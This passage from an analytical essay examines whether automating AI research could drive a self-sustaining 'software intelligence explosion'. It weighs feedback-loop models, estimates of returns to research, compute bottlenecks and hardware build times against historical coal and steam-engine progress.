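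Allen accepts that mining itself improved little but points out that buyers cared about the delivered price, which fell as transport improved. There is also evidence that the location of coal mattered. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) studied the populations of European cities from 1300 to 1900 and found that cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750 but substantially faster afterwards. They also used distance to rocks of the age in which most coal formed, to check that the result did not arise because people looked for coal near growing cities.

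Cheap fuel could have drawn industry to the coalfields even if industry did nothing to improve mining. An input can also be necessary without creating strong feedback. A steam engine stops when its boiler runs dry, but doubling the water supply does not double its power. Coal may likewise have kept growth from ending without making it fast. Wrigley compares Britain with a country that has no coal, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much a small improvement in one part of the loop speeds up the rest.

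The energy argument challenges the idea that population growth came from outside the loop. In *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz used English county populations from 1086 to 1750 and found that the switch from wood to coal markedly changed how population grew. If coal supported more people, who then bought more coal, some of the demand that Clark and Jacks describe was feedback. That feedback would have been very slow, because children take years to grow up and form households.

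### What a weak loop would mean for AI

If long building times caused the old pace, AI software research should be much faster, because it can test an idea in days or months. If weak feedback was the cause, shorter turns may not speed it up much. Suppose coal output grew by 11 per cent in each five-year turn. If feedback caused all of that growth, cutting the turn to three months would shorten the doubling time to about 20 months. If feedback caused only a tenth of it, the shorter turn would make feedback add 1.1 per cent every three months, while outside causes still added about 2 per cent a year. Output would then take about 11 years to double.

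AI's quick growth so far is a poor test of its feedback, because so much money and staff came from outside. A better test would measure how much faster research goes when the AI improves but the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same.

A small early effect can also grow over time, as steam's did. Steam's yearly contribution to productivity rose tenfold after 1830, mostly through railways, which hardly existed when Watt built his engine. AI's contribution to research could likewise start small and grow quickly as AI does more of the work.

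## The view that AI software research escapes the old limits

Some researchers expect AI software to improve far faster than engines or furnaces did, even if the supply of chips stops growing. Their case depends on each turn of the software loop being short, because nobody has to build anything physical, and on the feedback being strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

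Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the case at length. It examines what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean self-sustaining acceleration under those conditions.

### Copying instead of building

A company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns, whereas a mine owner had to buy a new engine to benefit from a better design. After paying for a training run, the company can copy the new model to as many of its chips as it likes, without needing physical transport such as canals. Because it doesn't have to scrap any equipment, it avoids most of the cost that kept old engines in use in Lancashire mills.

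Skilled labour could grow in the same way. Training an apprentice took about seven years and produced one worker. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that they could run hundreds of thousands, each writing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) counted only a few hundred people working on software research at the leading companies.

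However, each copy may do much less than a human researcher. The first AI systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, though the computing needed should fall as algorithms improve. Guesses at the initial speedup in research range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative.

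### How long one turn takes

The table gives a rough length for each step of the software loop. The 13 weeks for training a new base model come from Forethought's estimate of about three months. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to show which steps matter most.

| Step | New base model | New post-training only |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and plan | 1 day | 1 day |
| Experiments on small models | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
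| Training run | 13 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Evaluation | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Internal use by researchers | 1 week | 1 week |
| Whole turn | About 19 weeks | About 7 weeks |

A 19-week turn is about one-fourteenth as long as the five-year turn used earlier for coal, but the AI's thinking takes up very little of it. At ten words a second, an AI could write a 5,000-word research plan in just over eight minutes. Making it think ten times faster would save less than a day per turn, unless the extra thought also led to shorter experiments and training runs.

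Companies can overlap turns of the loop by testing the next set of ideas while a model is still training, much as mine owners could sink several pits at once. This produces more improvements each year but doesn't shorten the wait before any one improvement can help researchers find the next.

### How AI labour turns slowing progress into acceleration

Economists usually assume that new ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In a standard equation, which Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones, progress depends on research effort and on the level already reached:

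rate of improvement = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays constant and the feedback strength is 1 − β. When β is above zero, the feedback strength is below one, so each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

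The result can change if AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of computing, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it, so L = A × C. Substituting this into the equation gives

rate of improvement = k × C^λ × A^(1 − β + λ)

When AI does the research, better algorithms also add researchers, which raises the feedback strength by λ and puts it above one whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the feedback strength is 0.2 with a fixed human staff but 1.2 with AI labour, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. If β were 1.25 instead, AI labour would raise the feedback strength only to 0.75, and progress would still slow down.

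A simple example from Forethought shows this without algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the second and third doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

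The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above one. The table ignores duplicated work and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days.

| Returns to software research | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
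| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Even in the top row, efficiency would rise 32-fold in about ten months, whereas the average pumping engine took from 1769 to the 1840s to improve roughly tenfold.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate these returns by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Forethought relied mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate and collects others, including Ho and Whitfill's for language models and Erdil and colleagues' for chess.

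| Field | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
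| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values below one. The first row is the most encouraging for proponents because it concerns the type of AI most likely to do the research. Forethought acknowledges that the older fields are weaker evidence.

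Much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement over how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86. If efficiency tripled each year, the returns would be ln 3 / 0.86, or about 1.3. The other estimates of efficiency growth given earlier imply returns of 0.5, for 1.5-fold growth a year, and 2.7, for Ho's guess of tenfold growth.

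These calculations mix different periods, because many of the efficiency data are from before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Counting researchers also leaves out the growing amount of computing they have for experiments, which may explain some of the gains. And most estimates are of the computing needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing needed to run a trained model.

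The measured gains may also overstate what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because some came from methods whose advantage grew as companies trained larger models. Tadepalli puts the part that doesn't depend on scale at only 9 per cent a year, which would make the returns about 0.1. That is probably too low for this purpose, because a company that already has plenty of chips could still benefit from a new method that only works well at large scale.

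### Adding other industries and investment

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns, even if software alone would not cross that threshold.

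Burtsev similarly finds that a loop can sustain itself across an industry whose companies learn from one another, even if no single company could sustain it. In a hypothetical case with two companies, each improvement leads to 0.7 as much further improvement inside the company that made it, so the effect would die out there. If it also leads to 0.4 as much in the other company, the total is 1.1, and improvement across the pair keeps growing.

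In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to theoretically infinite growth within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. But feedback from hardware and the wider economy brings back some of the delays that the software-only case avoids, because a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips.

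### Efficiency and capability

The basic equation treats having more AI researchers as a substitute for having better ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on tasks the AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

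Unlimited computing would raise research output only so far if AI could do only some of the research tasks. Suppose AI could do half of them. Humans would still have to do the other half, and the tasks cannot easily substitute for one another. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, research output could rise at most 2^(1 / (1 − 0.61)), or about sixfold. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

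If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, research also hits a limit, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. If those chips supplied three times as much labour as the human staff, total research could never exceed four times the human level, however many tasks the AI learned to do. Making the AI more efficient has the same effect as adding researchers, because the same chips then supply more labour.

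Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizons of leading models, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to humans. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range from 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

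Both returns must be above one for self-sustaining acceleration. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for his inputs, both were above one in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading that as a probability, since the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases, which is a sturdier finding. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

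His model leaves out experimental compute, which makes acceleration look easier. It also never lets AI take over all research tasks, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best humans as only an efficiency gain. Those two assumptions may make acceleration look harder. Even so, separating capability from efficiency weakens the original case, because strong progress in one cannot make up for weak progress in the other.

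### Ord's limit on explosive growth

With returns of 3, the fifth doubling of efficiency takes 4.8 days. If each turn of the loop takes 19 weeks, it would have to multiply efficiency about 200 million times to keep up that pace. Even a seven-week turn would have to multiply it about 1,200 times. The equation allows this pace because it assumes that every small improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it.

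Ord replaces continuous feedback with separate turns, each with its own generation time. He proves that growth can reach a vertical asymptote, a date before which the quantity passes every finite level, only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of infinitely many turns add up to a finite total.
- The quantity keeps growing without any upper limit.

Turns of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to 4 years. Turns of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. Turns with a fixed minimum length don't either, because only a limited number of them fit into any period. In both cases, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite, however large the gain per turn.

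A minimum turn length can make a large difference. Suppose the first turn takes six months, each later turn takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and each multiplies efficiency by 1.5. With no minimum, infinitely many turns would fit into 60 months. If no turn can take less than one month, the loop reaches that minimum after 17 turns and about 50 months, when efficiency has risen nearly 1,000-fold. By month 60, efficiency has risen about 57,000-fold, and it continues to double every 1.7 months.

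Ord thinks a path like this is quite plausible. Progress would start at a steady human pace, speed up as turns of the loop became shorter, and settle at a much faster machine pace before levelling off. A minimum turn length rules out infinite growth but still allows a great deal of acceleration. In the example, the doubling time falls from about ten months to under two.

Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training runs and experiments, which would lower the minimum. But if a company needs half as much computing to train a model, it can finish in half the time or train a more capable model in the same time; it can't use the whole saving for both. Forethought notes that developers have usually been more excited by greater capability. Ord doubts that anyone can shorten the turns indefinitely.

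Returns above one over a few years are some evidence for future acceleration, but his result also implies that they aren't enough to predict how long the acceleration would last or how short each turn of the loop could become.

### Burtsev's limit on amplification

Burtsev calculates how fast feedback can amplify a small improvement when the improvement takes time to help further research. He defines R as the feedback gain divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The feedback gain counts only the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. For example, suppose a small improvement makes later research 3 per cent more productive through better AI, but using up an easy idea makes it 2 per cent less productive. R is then 1.5. An improvement's effects grow from one turn of the loop to the next if R is above one and fade if R is below one.

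However much research a company does, the rate of amplification cannot exceed

ln(R) / delay

With an R of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the value Burtsev uses in his scenarios, the limit is ln 1.5 / 0.5, or 0.81 a year. The extra capability from an early improvement then doubles every 10.3 months at best (12 × ln 2 / 0.81). This is the doubling-time formula given at the start, with R as the growth per turn.

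More research brings the loop closer to this limit but cannot take it any further. Suppose research at the present pace uses up easy ideas fast enough to lower its productivity at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year. With the same R and delay, Burtsev's equation then gives a doubling time of about 45 months. Ten times as much research throughput shortens the doubling time to 14 months, and 100 times as much shortens it to 10.7 months.

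Halving the delay would lower the limit itself to just over five months. Raising R would also lower it, but the required R soon becomes large. Doubling every month with a six-month delay would require an R of 64. The effect of delay supports the proponents' emphasis on quick turns, since a delay of weeks allows much faster amplification than one of years. It also makes doubling times of a few days very hard to reconcile with training runs that last months.

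### How much room algorithms have left

Steam engines eventually had little room left to improve, and the same may happen to algorithms. Engineers could calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, but proponents of software-driven acceleration have no comparable formula. Forethought accepts that physical limits would eventually end the acceleration, but says it is tremendously uncertain how far away those limits are.

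Ordinary computer algorithms have improved at very different rates. In one analysis that Forethought cites, close to half of the classes of algorithm gained almost no efficiency on large problems over several decades. On average, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Improvement can therefore continue for a long time, but for many problems it has already ended or never began.

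*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, is the proponents' main attempt to estimate how much room for improvement remains. They asked various people for ways AI could become more efficient than the human brain and for guesses at how large the gains would be, then had reviewers check the results. In a later comment, one of the authors called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range should be much wider. He added that a wider range would also make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

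The distance to the ceiling affects how much progress an acceleration produces more than how long it lasts. In Forethought's accelerating example, where doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Five doublings, about as many as separated a 1769 pumping engine from the limit for a Cornish boiler, would take 6.1 months and raise efficiency 32-fold. Twenty doublings would take just under eight months and raise it a millionfold. If each turn of the loop had a minimum length, the extra doublings would take longer.

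Acceleration can also stop well before progress does. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of its current methods, so R eventually falls below one. In one of his scenarios, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and drops below one when AI has covered 30 per cent of the distance to the limit. Feedback before, during and after the brief period when R exceeds one still cuts the time to reach the halfway point from 24 years to about 13. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model and had no direct measurements for most of them.

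A new approach can also raise the limit, as high-pressure steam did for engines. Burtsev allows for similar breakthroughs in AI, which could start a new period of acceleration after an earlier one ends.

Some limits may have little to do with efficiency. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks where answers can't be scored reliably, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

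## The view that AI research stays tied to computing hardware

A company can copy a better algorithm to all of its chips at once, but first it has to find out which algorithm is better. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change will improve a large model, so they train models to test it, and that takes chips. On this view, if a company suddenly had many more AI researchers, they would produce far more ideas than it could test. To make more progress on software, the company would then have to wait for new chips, much as a mine owner had to wait for a shaft to be dug.

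Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out this argument before disputing it. Researchers could make their experiments more efficient for a while, and progress might speed up a lot. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once researchers ran out of ways to save computing power, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, however many AI systems were working on it.

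### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. They took 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

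Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour of normal use, then multiplying the result by a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that family of models, the share falls to about 12 per cent.

The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computing operations is smaller than their share of the spending.

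The number of experiments a company can run depends mainly on how large each one is. If all of OpenAI's other research computing in 2024 had gone to experiments, it would have been enough for only about nine repeats of that year's final runs, but about 900 experiments at 1 per cent of that size, or 9,000 at 0.1 per cent. The case that hardware limits research is therefore much stronger if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

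OpenAI's total computing power has grown quickly, but not all of it goes to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and development used about half in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and that running products for customers used the other half.

Companies spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they find them valuable at current prices. But this spending does not show what a company would do if it suddenly had 1,000 times as much research labour and the same number of chips.

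### How far labour can replace computing

Economists often answer questions like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. With computing C and research labour L, the function is

research output = (w × C^r + (1 − w) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing matters relative to labour at the starting point. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^w × L^(1−w).

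Suppose the weights are equal, computing stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)^2, or about 266. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Upper limit |
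|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

Research labour and computing are complements when their elasticity of substitution is below 1, and a fixed amount of either one then eventually limits output. When the elasticity is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. Critics of software-driven acceleration have pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that value also held for AI research, a fixed supply of computing would cap research at about five times its present pace.

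The cap also depends on the weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, it equals 1 divided by computing's weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives a tenfold cap and a weight of 0.9 gives a cap of about 1.1-fold. Using equal weights assumes that labour and computing limit research equally today, which nobody has established.

The elasticity also affects whether progress can accelerate. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, which ignored experiments, the feedback strength was 0.2 with a fixed human staff and 1.2 when AI did the research. If experiments matter, the feedback strength approaches 1.2 only when the elasticity is above 1 and AI labour is abundant. When the elasticity is 1, with equal weights, labour contributes half as much and the total is 0.7. When it is below 1, labour's contribution shrinks as computing becomes the limit, and the total falls towards 0.2.

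### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this elasticity for leading AI companies. It used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, and wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. Computing prices came from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

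Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that keeps its costs down should satisfy

ln(computing per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant.

If wages double relative to the price of computing and σ is 2, the company quadruples its computing per worker. If σ is 0.5, it adds only about 41 per cent. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

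This version treats all computing alike. But a company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to improve them, so Whitfill and Wu also tried an equation that counts frontier experiments, each the size of a leading training run or a fixed fraction of it. They calculated this count by dividing the computing used for research by the computing used for training.

The two equations gave opposite results. The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing was 2.58 in the equation that counts raw computing, which makes them strong substitutes, and −0.10 in the one that counts frontier experiments. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

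| Data or method | Elasticity, raw computing | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The results differ because computing became much cheaper while training runs became much larger. The price of one operation fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought so much more computing that its share of their spending rose, as would be expected if computing were a good substitute for labour. But each frontier experiment needed so many more operations that its price rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

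Neither equation is clearly right. If the version with raw computing were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. That version's result is also weaker than the others in the table, because calculating computing prices differently lowers the elasticity to 0.89, just below the threshold.

The version with frontier experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although it is the input whose effect they want to measure. Training compute also appears on both sides of this equation, so the close fit to the data is partly automatic.

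The one-third ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs. If the actual ratio stayed the same every year, assuming the wrong one would change only the constant and neither elasticity. If the ratio changed over time, both elasticity estimates could be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Four companies provide little data, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Better methods could have raised both wages and computing per worker, which would look like substitution even if neither input could replace the other. Nearly all the research labour in the data was human, so applying any estimate to millions of AI researchers requires a large extrapolation.

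### Methods that need large models

Another reason some algorithms require more chips is that their benefits appear mainly in large models. This was true of both the switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and training data. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it already had. But if the old pattern continued, it would get much less from later research, because it could no longer train the larger models that made new methods pay off. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

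capability = training compute × the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

If training compute is 100, doubling efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, even to 1,000, does not increase capability until the company buys more chips.

The same pattern can also make good ideas hard to recognise, because a method that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent at full size. Without enough chips, no one would find out. Small tests helped mislead people about how to balance model size and data. In 2020 researchers recommended putting most extra computing into larger models rather than more data, but by 2022 another team had found that the two should grow equally. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 tests. The two rules perform about equally well in the range of those tests, and their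 results differ only at larger scales.

The Transformer is a less worrying example. In small experiments, a modern version was already about eight times as efficient as the older type of network, so researchers did not need a huge model to see that it was promising.

Past research may also have favoured large-scale methods because companies expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the historical pattern would exaggerate the effect of a hardware limit. There is little direct evidence for this, because no leading company has gone years without adding chips.

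The measurements are also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Better tuning of the older networks might have narrowed the gap. They also left out developments after 2023, including the training methods used for models that reason at length before they answer.

### A forecast in which computing growth slows

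If experiments limit research, slower growth in computing would also slow progress in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect on time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete. In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. After a short adjustment,

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute).

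Here s is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. They estimated s at about 0.45, and cited an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, if both kinds of computing quadrupled every year, time horizon would double about every seven months. If both only doubled every year, their continuous growth rate would halve, and time horizon would double about every 14 months.

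The forecast used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and assumed that computing kept getting cheaper at its past rate. Projected growth stayed near the historical trend until about 2028 and then slowed. AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month, at 50 per cent reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the historical trend.

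Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work falls in the slow period. Suppose the growth rate halves after three years. A milestone four years away on the old trend then takes five years, because the fourth year's progress takes two years. A milestone eight years away takes 13 years.

The delays would also be longer if extra computing brought smaller and smaller gains, and there is weak evidence of this in the models tested. Allowing for it raised the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability from two years to seven.

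Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone. In their model, extra researchers, human or AI, have no effect on algorithms. The forecast therefore describes what would happen if computing were the limit, and is not evidence that it is. Another version lets human labour contribute to algorithms, at a weight estimated for OpenAI. In that version, halving the growth of computing cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but AI researchers were still left out.

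Past trends do not settle the matter either. Computing and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did much else at AI companies, including staff numbers. Time horizons have also grown faster recently than the forecast's seven-month doubling, so its dates look too late even if the link to computing is sound.

There are reasons to expect slower growth in computing. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018. But runs of more than about nine months probably waste money, and the trend would reach that length around 2027. Companies could compensate by adding chips faster, but that would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI infrastructure is already nearly $1 trillion a year.

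### Getting more research from the same chips

Proponents of software-driven acceleration reply that researchers can get much more out of a fixed stock of chips by running smaller experiments and predicting the results at full size. If OpenAI cut its experiments from 1 per cent of the size of its final runs to 0.1 per cent, it could run ten times as many. This works well if the ranking of improvements stays the same at every size, but the rule for balancing models and data shows that it sometimes changes. The necessary size could also change as researchers learn which small tests to trust.

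Better algorithms can also increase the number of experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability and run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles both inputs to research. In the production function above, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the elasticity, so the feedback strength in the example would return to 1.2 even if labour and computing were poor substitutes.

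Whether this works depends on how large a model researchers need to test. If test models have to keep up with ever more capable final models, better algorithms may not help. A more efficient method makes the final model more capable by the same factor as the test model, so a company with the same chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

Forethought replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet there has been no slowdown. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed, because companies were rapidly adding researchers and computing power over the same period, which could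 have made up for having fewer experiments.

Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They might choose more promising ideas, design tests that answer several questions at once, and stop failing runs early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The median answer was six times, which alone would exceed the cap of about five times implied by an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights. However, these are only eight guesses, and no company has tried it.

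Manufacturing estimates of how easily labour and capital substitute for each other may also be a poor guide to AI research. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Substitution also seems easier over longer periods, perhaps because people invent methods that suit whatever they have most of. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, for example by relying more on changes to the program around a model, which require little training of the model itself.

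Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. With 1,000 times the labour, output rises tenfold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1, and the gap widens as labour increases further. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the limits on computing, software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He bases his range for the elasticity mostly on his view that a cap of less than 10 or 30 times is implausible, which he draws from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

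### Trials that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve on this shaky evidence. The most direct experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare how much each team improved a model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

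Small changes would be unlikely to settle the question. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 41 per cent at 1 and 46 per cent at 2. Luck and differences in skill between teams could easily hide these gaps. Cutting a team's computing to a tenth would be much more informative, because output would fall to 18, 32 or 43 per cent of its former level at those same elasticities.

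A trial would also have to vary the size of the model that teams were trying to improve, since model size matters in only one of Whitfill and Wu's two equations. Several teams could have the same staff and chips but work on models of different sizes. If the teams with larger models made much less progress, the need for experiments near full size would be a real limit. Judging the results would require some large training runs, because improvements found in small tests might not work in larger models.

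Human teams could never provide the 1,000-fold increase in labour used in the example. AI labour might, but a company would have to count the chips that ran the AI researchers as well as those that ran the experiments. Otherwise a team with more AI researchers would also have more computing, and the company could not separate the effect of the extra labour from that of the extra computing.

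## How fast chips, power and data centres can be built

An AI company that needs more chips for experiments can usually get them in about six months if the chip factories, power supply and buildings already exist. Otherwise the wait grows to years, because a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. That is not much less than the two to ten years it took to build a British pit, furnace or railway. Yet AI computing has doubled in months, and some researchers argue that all physical production could double about once a year if machines did the work.

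### Building and waiting

The table separates the time it takes to make something from the time people spend waiting for parts, power or permission. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which uses data up to mid-2025. The production times for chips and transformers come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

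| Project | Building or making it | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | About 3 months to process the silicon | About 6 months from order to delivery |
| Power transformer | About 3 months | 2.5 to 2.8 years from order to delivery |
| Large data centre | 1 to 2 years | 4 years for power, on average, in the US |
| Data centre of a gigawatt or more | 1 to 3 years | As above |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 years, though past plants took up to 6 | Several years for a turbine |
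| More capacity in an existing chip factory | 6 to 12 months to install and adjust equipment | 12 to 18 months for the equipment |
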